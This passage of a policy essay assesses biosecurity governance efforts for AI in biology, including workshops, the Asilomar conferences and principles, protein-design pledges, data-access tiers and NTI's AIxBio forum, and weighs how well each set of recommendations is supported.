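RAND recommends different defences against different attackers. A lone individual with little money may give up if he cannot get materials or information. A well-funded group or a state can work around such barriers, so for these attackers RAND puts more weight on raising the cost of an attack and the chance of getting caught. It acknowledges that some measures would take years to build and that several would work less well if the United States acted alone.

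Few of these ideas were new by August. Participants in the Federation of American Scientists' roundtable had already supported layered defences in June 2025, including access controls, DNA screening, monitoring and preparedness. Participants at Livermore had argued in March that public health preparedness is a deterrent, because an attacker gains less from an outbreak that a country can detect and contain quickly. RAND made the same argument, which Axios highlighted. RAND's main addition was to match the measures to particular attackers and stages of an attack. That helps officials decide what to build first, but it is weak evidence that the workshops originated the measures.

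### Three other formats

The Federation of American Scientists held its one-day roundtable and published the report seven months later. Its staff drew on the discussion and their own later analysis to propose five policy options: a rapid programme for measuring uplift, long-term research funding, stronger DNA screening, managed access with monitoring, and better coordination within the US government.

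The report's executive summary presents these options as instructions, beginning with words such as "Create" and "Strengthen". The main text presents them as things that Congress, the executive branch or model developers "could" do. An official who reads only the summary therefore sees the firmer wording but often does not learn who is supposed to act.

The federation published the background papers it gave participants, so readers can compare them with the roundtable's findings. In his paper, Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute called for routine tests of whether AI models could help someone cause biological harm. The roundtable's central finding was that such testing had fallen behind the models. The participants may have reached that view from their own experience, or Chaudhry's paper may have drawn their attention to the problem.

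Chaudhry also mentioned a proposal to license especially risky AI tools for biology if dangerous capabilities clearly emerged. Licensing is not among the five options, and the federation does not explain whether participants rejected it, preferred something else or never discussed it. A legislator considering a licensing law would draw very different conclusions from each of these explanations.

The federation preserved one important disagreement among participants. Some thought design tools could save skilled people time by helping them choose experiments and fix mistakes. Others cautioned that unreliable data, variable experiments and the need for hands-on skill still made it hard to say how much AI would help. The federation warned policymakers not to assume that impressive answers from AI would work in a laboratory or that today's obstacles would last.

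One participant complained that research influencing policy in 2025 had appeared in 2024 and used AI models from 2022. The federation's own report had a shorter delay, with officials first able to read about the discussion seven months after it took place.

Livermore's organisers took the less common approach of comparing their 2026 workshop with one they had held in 2024. Buchanan and colleagues recall that AI in biology was "a new boutique issue" in 2024 but had become central by 2026. At the time of the first workshop, national policy had a clear direction after Covid-19, and people took US leadership for granted. By the second, the US government had closed or weakened several biosecurity institutions. Participants still valued the Biological Weapons Convention, the 1972 treaty that bans such weapons, but thought it could not resolve suspicions about its most powerful members.

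The comparison helps readers see which assumptions had failed, but it rests on the organisers' accounts of two conversations. If more optimistic people came to the second workshop, the mood could have changed even if everyone who attended both held the same views as before.

Livermore's main conclusions also omit some disagreements that appear in the accounts of the panels. One panel discussed whether biotechnology was where computing had been in 1975, just before personal computers spread. Optimists wanted people to fear biology less and accept that they could manage its risks but never eliminate them. Pessimists would not accept those risks. They insisted that some people would misuse the technology, and they wanted safeguards built in before anyone could get it. In the main conclusions, Buchanan and colleagues call the computing analogy "compelling" and write that the optimists' confidence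 "should guide our next policy choices", but they do not report that the pessimists changed their minds.

Another main conclusion is that technical barriers to biological weapons seem low and that nobody has a good explanation for why almost no one uses them. But the terrorism panel had explained why most terrorists would not want such weapons, and had judged them too difficult for the few small groups that might. The two passages can be partly reconciled, because the conclusion covers states as well as terrorists. Still, someone who read only the conclusions would misunderstand what the terrorism panel thought.

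DNA screening got even less space in the account of the panel on opportunities. Buchanan and colleagues write that participants debated how well it works, without giving either side's arguments. Participants in another panel criticised screening that relies on lists of known pathogens, because it may miss new or modified ones. Readers can't tell whether anyone raised the same objection in the opportunities panel, or whether anyone had an answer to it.

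The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense works more like a legislative committee. Its co-chairs, former US health secretary Donna Shalala and former homeland security secretary Tom Ridge, invite speakers to a public meeting, and the commission then issues recommendations in its own name. Readers can therefore tell who is responsible for the advice, which is often unclear after a private workshop.

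The Atlantic Council published an agenda with four panels for "Pandora's Prompt", the commission's meeting on 4 June 2026. AI developers and testers would discuss how far models could help an attacker, and security experts would discuss who might try. Another panel would cover defences beyond DNA screening, and the remaining one would cover the computing and automated research tools that AI systems depend on. People could register to attend, and the organisers promised to release a recording instead of a livestream.

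In July the commission made AI the sixteenth priority in its Apollo Program for Biodefense, a list of technologies it wants the United States to develop against biological threats. The commission's addendum calls for investment in disease surveillance, diagnostics, treatments and tools for tracing the origin of an outbreak. It also calls for ways to mark AI-generated designs, secure testing of AI models, and monitoring of DNA suppliers and automated laboratories. It gives no budget or deadline. The commission addresses much of the list to governments at all levels, industry and international partners without assigning specific responsibilities.

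The commission cites its June meeting in the addendum, but this does not show that the meeting changed the commissioners' minds. They presumably held a meeting on AI because they already thought the subject was important, and they might have added it to the list without one. The organisers also anticipated some of the advice by setting aside a whole panel for defences beyond DNA screening before any speaker could argue for them.

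In the addendum, the commission states without citing a source that people with modest scientific backgrounds write significantly stronger plans for acquiring biological weapons when they can use a leading AI model. It does not mention Active Site's laboratory trial, which found no clear benefit for novices. Both results can be true, because writing a plan and doing laboratory work require different skills.

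### A simulated attack

In a tabletop exercise, participants talk through an invented crisis as the organisers reveal it in stages. NTI and the Munich Security Conference, an annual meeting on international security, held one in February 2025 for 14 senior leaders and experts. *Safeguarding Against Global Catastrophe* (Severance, O'Prey and colleagues, 2025) describes a fictional pandemic that begins when an extremist group releases a virus engineered with the help of AI.

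In the first stage of the scenario, officials see a suspicious outbreak spreading between countries. The participants discussed biological design tools and their lack of safeguards. In the second, investigators identify the group responsible and confirm that it used such tools, while AI also speeds up work on a vaccine. The participants considered how the same technology could help both attackers and defenders. The last stage is set a year later, after 60 million deaths. The participants were asked what governments and developers should do to prevent another attack.

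An exercise like this can make an unfamiliar danger vivid to senior people who would never read a technical report. It can also reveal that nobody knows who is supposed to act. But it cannot show how likely the attack is, because the attack succeeds only if the organisers write it that way. The death toll was also an input to the discussion, since it came from the scenario's epidemiological model, which two people at the consulting firm Deloitte had developed.

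Severance and colleagues list the scenario's plausibility as their first finding. That may be a reasonable expert judgement, but the exercise did not test it. Their fictional group had apocalyptic aims, ample resources and trained scientists. A year later, participants at Livermore thought that combination unlikely. A joint discussion of why the two meetings differed might have been more useful than either conclusion alone.

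Severance and colleagues, not the participants, wrote the four recommendations. They called for research on safeguards, government institutes for AI safety and security, a global platform for sharing good practice, and greater use of AI for pandemic preparedness. NTI had already recommended an international forum in 2023 and started one in 2024, so that idea predated the exercise. Severance and colleagues also found that developers of AI models for biology could lead in creating safeguards, but none of the 14 participants worked for an organisation known mainly for building such models. A developer might have explained which safeguards were practical and which would slow legitimate research.

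### How much weight the recommendations can bear

A workshop can show that a group of knowledgeable people found a proposal reasonable, but it is harder to tell whether they would have reached the same conclusion with different background papers, a different chair or different colleagues. Organisers could test the influence of the papers by giving two similar groups the same question but different papers. If both groups recommended managed access, readers could be more confident that the idea did not simply come from the papers. None of the organisers discussed here reports such a comparison. It would be expensive and take twice as much expert time, which is already scarce.

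Recommendations without owners or deadlines may never be carried out. Buchanan and colleagues report that participants blamed poor US preparedness on a failure to carry out plans, not on a lack of them. Successive strategies had listed similar priorities for two decades, while money and attention rose after each crisis and then fell. Participants said that many disease surveillance methods, for example, had failed in practice because officials did not know what to do with the data or who was responsible for acting on it. Another general recommendation to improve surveillance would not resolve either question.

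Organisers have some good reasons to leave deadlines and responsible agencies out of their recommendations. They have no authority over government agencies, and an election or budget cut can make a deadline look foolish. Participants may agree on a goal but disagree about which agency should pursue it. Organisers could still publish the competing choices, or at least name the office that has to choose between them.

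Few organisers return later to see what happened to their advice. Livermore's comparison with its earlier workshop mostly covers how circumstances and opinions had changed, with much less on what became of particular proposals. The biodefense commission does more to pursue its recommendations. According to the Atlantic Council, it has promoted them to senior US officials since 2015 through further meetings and reports. This persistence may help a proposal survive a change of government. It also gives the commission an interest in claiming success, so someone else should judge whether its efforts were decisive.

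Researchers can also develop recommendations without holding a meeting. *Prioritizing Feasible and Impactful Actions to Enable Secure AI Development* collected proposals from earlier reports and assessed how feasible and effective each was likely to be. It prioritized seven strategies containing twelve measures. In this kind of review, a persuasive speaker cannot dominate the discussion, and other researchers can repeat the assessment. But the ratings are predictions, and a review can only choose among ideas already published. If the earlier reports neglected hospitals or small laboratories, the review may neglect them too.

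Structured surveys would make expert opinion easier to measure. In a Delphi survey, for example, experts answer the same questions privately, see a summary of the group's answers and reasons, and then revise their own. The organisers can report how many people support a measure, how confident they are and whether AI developers disagree with virologists. They can also ask how likely a specific result is by a given date, so that anyone can check the forecasts later.

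A survey would not correct for a poor choice of participants, and its precise numbers could make weak guesses look more reliable than they are. Experts may move towards the average because they have learned something or because they do not want to stand out, and either could explain why the forecasts of laboratory uplift described earlier converged. Organisers could help readers judge which by publishing people's first answers, their final answers and their reasons for changing them.

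Published dissents would preserve arguments that a survey might reduce to a number. A participant at Livermore who doubted DNA screening could have explained in a paragraph what it would miss and what to do instead. The organisers could have printed this anonymously, with any hazardous details removed. They may worry that a reluctant official will use a dissent as an excuse to do nothing, but an official who adopts the measure will probably hear the same objection from a company that has to pay for it, and would be better prepared after reading it in the report.

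## Conferences that write shared principles

A workshop's report doesn't oblige attendees to do anything. Some scientific conferences go further and publish principles for how members of a profession should behave, which they often ask people to sign. These principles have no legal force, so they matter only if people choose to follow them or if someone with power over those people adopts them.

People are more likely to keep such a promise when its duties are specific enough that they can tell if they have broken one. It also helps if the signatories are named, somebody monitors compliance, and violations have consequences. The texts on AI and biology mostly lack monitoring and consequences. The rules from the 1975 conference that served as their model gained both only when a government agency took them over.

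### Asilomar, 1975

In the early 1970s, researchers at two American laboratories learned to join DNA from different species and put it into living cells, which passed the new traits on. Nobody knew what an altered bacterium might do if it escaped. In 1974, the Stanford scientist Paul Berg and ten other leading researchers signed a letter asking for a voluntary pause on the experiments they thought most dangerous, until the field could meet and decide how to proceed. Clark (2025), in *A Scientific Reckoning Returns*, describes the meeting that followed at Asilomar. Most of the participants were molecular biologists, joined by a few legal experts and journalists.

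The scientists agreed to resume most of the work under graded containment, with stricter precautions for experiments of higher estimated risk. Low-risk experiments needed little more than good laboratory practice. Riskier ones needed specially equipped laboratories, or weakened organisms that could not survive outside the laboratory. The scientists considered a few experiments too dangerous to do with any precautions then available.

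The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds much of the country's biomedical research, used the conference statement as the blueprint for its guidelines, according to Rice University's *Biotechnology governance entreaties released, echoing legacy of 1975 recombinant DNA guidelines*. The statement also influenced the biosafety levels that laboratories around the world still use. This is much stronger evidence of influence than a later policy that happens to resemble a recommendation.

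People still disagree about whether the Asilomar conference deserves its reputation. Luis Campos, a historian at Rice who studies it, has described three competing memories: some people admire it as responsible self-government, others think it disrupted good research for no reason, and a third group sees it as an elite's attempt to avoid outside regulation. The Global Young Academy's *GYA Executive Committee members revisit the “Spirit of Asilomar”* also mentions the complaint that the meeting excluded the wider public.

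The organisers left out biological weapons too. Countries had recently signed the Biological Weapons Convention, and many people thought it had largely settled the matter. The omission looked serious when it later emerged that some states had defied the treaty. Critics add that the scientists concentrated on containment and so avoided ethical questions, such as whether people should redesign living things at all.

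The narrow agenda probably helped the scientists agree in a few days, but it also makes the 1975 meeting an awkward precedent for AIxBio, where the main worry is deliberate misuse. Containment rules help prevent accidents by scientists who try to follow them, but they do much less to stop someone who wants to start an outbreak.

### What makes a voluntary pledge hold

The scientists of 1975 had two advantages that AI developers and biologists lack today. Only a handful of laboratories worldwide could do the experiments, so the researchers mostly knew one another and could expect colleagues to notice a breach. They also depended heavily on one funder, the NIH, and once it had adopted the rules, a laboratory that ignored them risked its grants. A private company that took no NIH money did not face that penalty, and private companies now build the strongest AI models.

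Voluntary commitments can fall short when companies have no common funder or regulator, as with DNA suppliers. *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain*, by the US think tank IFP, concludes that two decades of voluntary measures have not produced enough screening. IFP estimates that roughly 80% of commercial suppliers would have to screen to reduce the risk meaningfully. A supplier that screens pays for staff and software and may lose impatient customers to one that does not.

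*It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*, an article in The Scientist by an author from a DNA company, makes a similar case. It calls for national standards, oversight and "real consequences" for suppliers that ignore them. The company has a commercial interest in such rules, but IFP reached much the same conclusion about voluntary screening.

A pledge without penalties can still be useful. A junior researcher can point to it when a supervisor wants to cut corners, and a scientist who has signed in public will be embarrassed if colleagues discover a breach. A funder or journal can also make the pledge a condition of grants or publication, much as the NIH did, but only if it contains duties that an administrator could apply.

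### The protein-design commitments

On 25 October 2023, the Institute for Protein Design at the University of Washington held a summit in Seattle on the safety of AI in protein design. Protein designers use AI to create proteins not found in nature, mainly for medicines, vaccines and industrial enzymes. At the summit, they met with biosecurity and cybersecurity specialists, funders, and officials from the White House science office, according to the institute's *Results from our summit on responsible AI*. The institute announced afterwards that it would join a community effort to write voluntary guidelines.

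Five days after the summit, President Biden signed an executive order on AI that promised stronger standards for DNA screening. The summit is unlikely to have caused the order, since officials could hardly have written something so broad in five days. The summit's link to the guidelines is much better documented. UW Medicine's *Protein designers join call for responsible AI development* traces them to discussions during and after the meeting.

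The scientists published the result on 8 March 2024 as *Community Values, Guiding Principles, and Commitments for the Responsible Development of AI* (2024). The Decoder initially reported 131 signatories. A week after publication, Rosetta Commons' *A global commitment to the responsible development of AI tools* (2024) gave the number as 154, from 28 countries. The list had reached 186 by 24 April 2025. It includes the Nobel laureates David Baker and Frances Arnold, two researchers at Google DeepMind, and scientists at Chinese universities.

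The 2025 list puts the AI researcher Yann LeCun and the former White House official Raj Panjabi under "supporters", a separate heading that seems to be for people who do not lead protein-design research. Rosetta Commons, a network of laboratories that develop protein-modelling software, counted both men among the signatories, although supporters approve of the commitments without promising, as signatories do, to carry them out.

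Some of the ten commitments are too general to test, such as the promise to do research that benefits society. Signatories also agree to help in disease outbreaks, report worrying research practices, explain the risks of their work, and meet regularly to review new capabilities. Under the fifth commitment, they evaluate their own design software and try to fix any meaningful risk before release. If they cannot fix it, they should limit the release.

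Each signatory largely decides what counts as a meaningful risk. Under the principles, scientists should also never overstate risks or use them as "an unjustified excuse to limit open science". That wording probably made it easier for people who share their software freely to sign, but a signatory could also quote it to justify releasing a questionable tool.

#### Buying DNA only from suppliers that screen

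In the third and most specific commitment, signatories promise to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that demonstrate "industry-standard biosecurity screening practices". The reasoning is that a protein designed on a computer cannot hurt anyone until somebody makes it, and making it usually starts with ordering DNA.

The promise could reduce risk only by taking business away from suppliers that do not screen, because someone planning an attack would not sign it. The 186 signatories include the heads of some large laboratories, but they are a small part of the market. The authors suggested ways to increase the pressure, including a shared list of acceptable suppliers and a rule that scientists must use one of them to publish. A journal that adopted this rule would apply it to many researchers who never signed. Suppliers that screen would gain customers, and the supporters include Emily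 Leproust of Twist Bioscience and Kevin Flyangolts of Aclid.

An auditor could check compliance fairly easily by comparing a laboratory's DNA orders since March 2024 with a list of suppliers that screen. But the text assigns no one to do this and sets no penalty for a breach. Signatories also signed as individuals, and UW Medicine notes that a signature does not imply the employer's endorsement. A university's purchasing office could therefore contract with a cheaper supplier that does not screen without breaking any promise of its own.

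Some signatories' later conduct does fit the other commitments. Neil Thomas of EvolutionaryScale and Brian Hie, one of the scientists behind Evo 2, both signed. The teams behind Evo 2 and EvolutionaryScale's protein model ESM3 trained them without some of the available data on viruses. Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues (2026) report in *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* that this made the models worse at tasks involving viruses. Leaving out such data is the kind of precaution the fifth commitment calls for, although the teams might have taken it anyway.

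The community continued this work in January 2025, when Rosetta Commons, the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, Sentinel Bio and others held a public event and then a workshop (Rosetta Commons, *Biodesign in Focus*, 2025). The report of that month's *Responsible Biodesign Workshop* recommended DNA screening that can handle AI-designed sequences, better assessment of risks and benefits, and lasting contact between scientists and policy experts. These activities are evidence that the organisers took the text seriously, but a count of DNA orders would be better evidence of whether the signatories did.

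### The Spirit of Asilomar, 2025

In February 2025, more than 300 people, over twice as many as in 1975, gathered at Asilomar for the fiftieth anniversary of the original conference. To address the old complaint about elitism, Campos and his fellow organisers invited social scientists, artists, journalists and policymakers as well as biologists, and set aside places for younger researchers. Kosmehl, who works for the campaign group Save Our Seeds, attended on a grant and wrote about it for a website critical of genetic engineering.

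The organisers also put weapons and AI on the agenda, and participants discussed them along with synthetic cells, the release of engineered organisms outside the laboratory, and the future of biotechnology.

Inf'OGM (2025), a French publication that covers genetically modified organisms, wrote that the conference had failed to produce a joint statement. The organisers had chosen instead to have small groups draft statements, called entreaties, and revise them over about three months. An entreaty would go into a public archive at Rice if at least 30 participants, about a tenth of those attending, agreed to write or endorse it by name, and 27 entreaties were archived.

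This method improves on a staff summary because readers can count the endorsers and see who they are. It also let participants support one idea without accepting a compromise on everything else. But a tenth is a low threshold, so two groups could publish opposite recommendations under the same rule. An official who hears that a proposal "came out of Asilomar" might also not realise that most participants had never endorsed it.

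One entreaty condemns biological weapons, which the 1975 meeting had avoided. It came from a group led by Andrew Weber and by David Relman, the microbiologist whose work testing a chatbot appears earlier. Another covers AI and biotechnology. According to Rice University, its authors proposed several measures:

- Developers would build safeguards into new AI tools so that investigators could trace harmful outputs.
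- DNA suppliers would use screening that can recognise dangerous sequences even when they are new.
- Suppliers would keep confidential records of orders and reveal them only under set conditions.
- Institutions would sort access into levels according to risk, as laboratories already do with biosafety, and add other checks on users.

In the entreaty itself, *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Biotechnology*, Bromberg and colleagues (2025) acknowledge that many such safeguards do not yet exist or have not been properly tested. They also want countries to create incentives for using the safeguards and to make national rules compatible. These are reasonable as research goals, but a laboratory head could endorse all of them without changing anything right away.

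Participants had a recent example of why one developer's caution is not enough. The developers of a genome model had left data on human viruses out of its training, but within a month of publication an outside user had trained the model on such data and shared the altered version.

#### A proposal to control the data

If anyone can retrain a model, one response is to control the data that would make the retraining dangerous. A group of researchers developed this idea after the conference, and few recommendations in this field have such a well-documented link to a meeting. The group published the proposal in *Science* as *Biological data governance in an age of AI* (Bloomfield, Black and colleagues, 2026), and the longer paper by Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues gives the details. Michael Imperiale and Russ Altman, two of the three leaders of the conference's AI discussions, co-wrote the *Science*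 paper. In a podcast, *Why Data Governance Is the Key to AI Biosecurity* (Rozenshtein, Pannu and Bloomfield, 2026), two of the paper's authors discussed how the proposal originated at the anniversary meeting.

The proposal divides biological data into five levels. The vast majority of data would fall in the lowest level and stay unrestricted. Each higher level would cover data that could give more help to someone training a model to design more dangerous pathogens, and access would be stricter. For the most sensitive data, approved scientists would work inside a secure computer system, where they could run analyses but not take the data away. Health researchers already use such systems for patient records.

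The controls would apply mainly to new data, since nobody can withdraw data that is already public. The authors also want governments to lift the restrictions on any pathogen causing a serious outbreak, because scientists need to share data quickly during one. The exception would not allow that if it took weeks to approve.

Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge that the main weakness is their assumption that a model needs a particular kind of data to gain a particular dangerous ability. If models can work out the same things from ordinary sequence data, the levels would protect much less than they appear to. They call their categories hypotheses and want experiments to test them. Testing before restricting is sensible, because a badly drawn restriction would burden honest scientists for little benefit.

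According to the abstract in *Science*, more than 100 researchers endorsed an appeal to prevent harmful uses of AI after the conference, and a much smaller group later proposed the detailed framework for governing the data. News reports have overstated the framework's support. Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026), for example, reported that more than 100 researchers had endorsed it. Someone can agree that certain data needs protection and still object to the framework's five levels. Putting the framework into practice would also require funders or governments with the power to impose it.

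### The Asilomar principles of 2026

Allison Berke, a lead author on the data proposal, also helped write the next Asilomar text. She directs work on chemical and biological weapons at the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, which held its own conference at Asilomar in April 2026. The center followed the Asilomar tradition, but its meeting was about weapons from the start, nuclear as well as biological.

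In June the organisers published seven principles. Berke, Herzog and colleagues (2026), in *The Asilomar Principles for Governing AI Applications in Nuclear and Biological Security*, set them out at some length. They are a different text from the Asilomar AI principles that the Future of Life Institute published in 2017, which Chaudhry and Klein (2024) mention among the institute's early work. In plain words, the seven are:

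1. **Protect human survival.** AI systems must strengthen the barriers against using nuclear and biological weapons and never weaken them.
2. **Keep humans in control of nuclear weapons.** AI must not start or authorise a nuclear attack. People must be able to overrule any system that advises them, even when time is short, and civilian and military authorities must be able to audit it.
3. **Prevent the spread of weapons and keep relations between armed states stable.** Governments should make nuclear and biological research more secure, and agree on ways to stop AI from causing an escalation or a miscalculation.
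4. **Make developers help to anticipate the risks.** They should assess new capabilities before release, consider whether these make weapons easier to get or more tempting to use, and support stronger oversight as the risks grow.
5. **Use AI responsibly in monitoring and verification.** Inspectors may use it to look for weapons programmes, but people must stay accountable for the conclusions, and the evidence must meet existing standards. Inspectors also have to protect privacy, secrets and the AI models themselves.
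6. **Include the whole world.** All countries should share the benefits of AI. Anyone who restricts dangerous capabilities should also try to reduce the reasons why states and others want them.
7. **Prevent disinformation and attacks on facilities.** Safeguards should stop people from using AI to spread convincing falsehoods about these weapons, and nuclear and biological sites should prepare for AI-assisted attacks and break-ins.

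#### Putting the principles into practice

An AI company following the fourth principle would test a model before release and ask weapons specialists to examine the results. It would also decide beforehand which result should delay the release, as several developers already do in their safety policies. But Berke and colleagues set no capability threshold, and they do not specify who should see the results or what a company must do after a bad result. A company could therefore find a serious problem, release the model anyway, and still argue that it had assessed the risk.

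Under the same principle, Berke and colleagues want governments to make companies' legal and financial obligations reflect the priority of preventing extinction. A legislature might respond by making developers liable for certain harms or requiring them to carry insurance, but the principle gives no guidance on which harms or how much insurance.

The first principle is harder to follow because it is absolute. A chatbot that helps a virologist work out why an experiment failed could do the same for someone with bad intentions. A developer that took "never" literally would have to block help with much ordinary virology, including work on vaccines. In practice, it would have to weigh benefits against risks and perhaps use managed access for the most sensitive functions. The principle gives no guidance on how to weigh them.

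A government could apply the fifth principle more directly. For example, an agency that uses AI to flag suspicious orders for biological materials could require the software supplier to record which data led to each flag and to explain the reason in terms an official can check. A trained person would review the case before anyone accused the customer. The agency could write these requirements into a contract and audit them later.

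The International Atomic Energy Agency has inspectors who could adopt such standards for nuclear sites. Biology has no international equivalent, because the Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectorate.

#### Who adopted them

The organisers' secretariat adopted the Asilomar principles "on the basis of deliberations among more than 100 experts". The participants did not sign them, and the secretariat did not claim that 100 experts had agreed to them.

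The conference programme from the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies gives some idea of how much participants could have contributed to the principles. On the first afternoon, they split into three groups for 75 minutes to discuss nuclear forecasting, biological threats and governance. The groups were also to discuss possible guiding principles "if time permits". The principles were then one of four topics in the two-hour closing session on the second day. The six people listed to lead that session were the five who wrote the principles and Zoe Gastelum of the Sandia laboratory.

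Outsiders cannot tell which principles the participants debated, or whether the OpenAI and Google DeepMind staff who spoke at the conference objected to the one on developers. The participants may well have agreed with most of what the secretariat wrote, and the secretariat kept deliberating after the conference. Getting 100 people to sign would have taken months and probably softened the wording, and some officials could not have signed at all. The organisers could have let participants endorse each principle by name, as the 2025 meeting did.

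### A standing forum and a second conference

The organisers consider the principles unfinished and call them the first statement of an "Asilomar Process", which they want a standing forum to accompany. Herzog and colleagues propose that AI developers and outside security experts use the forum to decide together which new capabilities need closer scrutiny or limits.

Shaw, Herzog and Potter (2026), in *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age*, call this the "missing standing forum" and argue that existing diplomacy is too slow. Countries reviewing the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2026 removed every mention of AI from their draft but still failed to agree on a final document. Large AI summits move faster, but Shaw and colleagues think nuclear and biological weapons get too little attention there among the other subjects.

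The need for a new forum is less obvious in biology, because NTI already runs one. The new one would also cover nuclear weapons, and its members would jointly assess particular capabilities. These joint assessments would be valuable, but they would also be the hardest part to arrange. Companies would have to show outsiders test results for unreleased models, and somebody would have to decide what happens when the experts want a limit and the company does not. Shaw and colleagues leave these questions open.

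The organisers plan a second Asilomar conference for April 2027, with the UN Institute for Disarmament Research and the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab as partners. The directors of both organisations spoke at the first conference. Shaw and colleagues admit that the next phase has to reach companies and investors who do not yet see these weapons as their responsibility. They also warn that a process dominated by powerful Western states and rich companies would lack legitimacy.

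Shaw and colleagues write that several leading AI companies and several states have endorsed the need for the process to continue, but they do not name them. Supporting more meetings commits a company to very little, since it can attend every year without changing how it releases a model. If a company signed a specific duty in 2027, such as showing outside biologists its test results a month before each release, outsiders could check whether it met each deadline.

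## International forums and diplomacy

A one-off conference usually ends before anyone has tried to follow its recommendations, but the members of a standing forum meet again and can check what happened to earlier proposals. They can also revise documents and look for new risks between meetings. A standing forum needs permanent staff and money, however, and whoever provides these gains a lasting say over the agenda.

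The staff and members of NTI's forum have also taken their concerns to diplomats, who work under rules that make agreement much harder.

### NTI's standing forum

NTI began in 2024 by asking experts in synthetic biology, machine learning and international security to outline how a forum might work. The first meeting was online on 10 and 11 April. According to NTI, more than 25 people took part, including staff from Anthropic and Google DeepMind, experts from China, India and Nigeria, and representatives of multilateral institutions. Participants wanted to involve countries without advanced AI. One said that people have to invest to get the benefits of AI, but "the risks will come for free". At a later meeting, participants responded to a white paper by NTI staff with advice on how to structure the forum.

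Members of the forum, now named the AIxBio Global Forum, aim to reach a shared understanding of the risks, develop and spread tools and practices that reduce them, and get national and international rules adopted.

Two working groups do much of the technical work. One deals with biological design tools, and the other with horizon scanning (looking for developments that may soon matter), risk assessment, and evaluations (tests of what an AI model can do). Each group sends its drafts to the full forum for discussion. NTI writes that this gives the forum's statements "the full weight of international consideration", but does not explain in its public description what happens when members disagree with a draft.

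In 2024 NTI planned regular meetings of both groups through 2025 and a meeting of the full forum that December. One discussant valued the expertise in neighbouring fields, such as DNA screening and laboratory automation, because AI might become much more dangerous as those fields develop. The organiser of a single workshop could invite the same people but would find it harder to bring them back when the technology changed.

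### The July 2025 statement

In July 2025 more than 35 experts signed the AIxBio Global Forum's *Statement on Biosecurity Risks*, and the list has since grown to 43. The signatories include the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao, the geneticist George Church, and Helen Clark, a former prime minister of New Zealand. Several work at Chinese institutions.

They warned that AI could make it easier for someone to cause an outbreak, make the worst possible outbreak worse, and weaken defences such as disease surveillance, medicines and DNA screening. They thought that, without adequate safeguards, AI-designed pathogens more dangerous than natural ones might become feasible "within the next few years". They also worried about AI agents that plan and run experiments with little human oversight.

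The signatories' own request was very general. They asked governments, industry, academia, philanthropy and civil society to work together on safeguards and rules. The more specific requests are in NTI's *International Experts Urge Collective Action to Address Emerging AIxBio Risks*, the announcement that accompanied the statement:

- Governments and private funders should invest in safeguards for biological AI tools, guided by a comprehensive research agenda.
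- Funders of life science should reward responsible development, consider biosafety and biosecurity when they choose projects, and work with an initiative named the Bio Funders Compact.
- Governments should promote good practices, as experts develop them, through guidelines, regulations and financial incentives.

NTI made these recommendations in its own name, so those who signed the statement do not necessarily support them. NTI wrote that the experts were calling on AI companies and scientists to act, but it gave neither group a separate task. A company could therefore welcome the statement without having to change anything.

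Anjali Gopal of Anthropic signed, but nobody from OpenAI or Google DeepMind did, though a Google DeepMind employee is in the forum. Employers' rules on public statements might explain this as easily as disagreement.

### The horizon scans

The forum has also begun to publish regular forecasts. Nikki Teran, a consultant who signed the statement, wrote the first two. The first, *AIxBio Horizon Scan Winter 2025-2026*, draws on interviews and other exchanges with 21 experts in late 2025. NTI published it in March 2026.

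Teran expected that within 6 to 18 months, laboratories would become more automated and AI agents would get much better at using biological tools. She thought that in two to five years, general-purpose models would probably manage biological research at least as well as human experts. Trained scientists currently provide some protection against misuse because they may notice when an experiment looks wrong. A laboratory without people would lose that protection, so its designers would have to build in a replacement.

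The experts disagreed about how fast this would happen. Some considered genome models such as Evo revolutionary, while others found them underwhelming. They also disagreed about whether biologists already had enough data and needed only a smarter system to connect it, or whether the data was too messy and incomplete for any large leap. The dispute over data matters for the controls proposed after the 2025 Asilomar conference, which are based on the assumption that models need particular data to gain dangerous abilities.

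In May NTI published the second scan, *AIxBio Horizon Scan* (Teran, 2026). Teran found steady but incremental technical progress since the first scan and thought the larger changes were in policy, including a bipartisan US bill to require DNA screening.

NTI plans to publish a scan every six months. For each one, it invites roughly 10 to 20 experts, including people who took part before, and the forum's working group reviews the draft. Asking the same people again makes it easier to see when they change their minds, but they may repeat a shared mistake. Another weakness is that Teran mostly describes future developments as "likely" without giving a probability. If she asked each expert for a percentage and a date, readers could later check who had been right.

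### Managed access to design tools

NTI has developed one recommendation over a longer period than a single workshop would allow. Its *Developing Guardrails for AI Biodesign Tools* (November 2024) proposed a written framework for managed access, and Carter and Butchello provided one in *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (January 2026). They held six interviews with people who had tried or considered managed access, then interviewed 15 others and gathered comments on a full draft at a virtual workshop in September 2025. The text is theirs alone, and Sentinel Bio funded the project.

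For Carter and Butchello, the risk depends on both what a tool can do and how much of it a user receives. A developer can hand over the full model, including its code, its training data and its weights, the numbers a model learns in training. The user can then run, retrain and share it without supervision and remove any built-in safeguards, and the developer cannot take it back. If the developer instead keeps the model on its own computers and lets users send requests to it, the developer can watch for unusual patterns and cut someone off, so Carter and Butchello would accept lighter checks on these users.

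| Risk level | Example | Who may have the full model | Who may use a hosted version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (very low) | A model that predicts whether proteins will interact | Anyone | Anyone |
| 2 (low) | A broad model of proteins or genomes, without laboratory validation | Identified, legitimate users | Anyone |
| 3 (medium) | A model that designs variants of a virus used in gene therapy | Identified, legitimate users with a reason to use the tool | Identified, legitimate users |
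| 4 (high) | A model trained on the genomes of high-risk pathogens and validated with new laboratory data | Identified, legitimate users with a specific project that requires the tool | Identified, legitimate users with a reason to use the tool |

The lightest check would confirm an email address or phone number and an affiliation with a relevant institution or group. Users who must justify their access might also join a video call or present government identification, and show that they belong to the scientific community, for example through publications. For a specific project, the developer might read grant documents or contact a colleague who knows the work. Even these checks are lighter than those many DNA suppliers make on high-risk orders, which often include a biosafety officer's signed approval. Carter and Butchello accept the difference because a design tool produces information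 and no physical material.

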